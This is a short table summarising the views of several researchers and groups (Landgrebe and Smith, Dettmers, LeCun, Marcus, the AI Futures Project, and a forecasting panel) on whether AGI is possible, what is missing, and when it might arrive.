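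| Position | Is AGI possible? | What is missing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | No | Mathematical models of complex systems | Never |
| Dettmers | Not in practice, if it includes physical work | Chips that can keep improving, and affordable data for robots | None |
| LeCun | Yes, though he rejects the term | Algorithms: models of the world and planning | Several years to a decade from 2024, or much longer |
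| Marcus | Yes | Algorithms: explicit reasoning and models of the world | Not by the end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | Nothing fundamental; AI speeds up the remaining research | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Probably: 80 per cent that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists | No single answer; most researchers in the 2025 survey thought scaling alone wouldn't be enough | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
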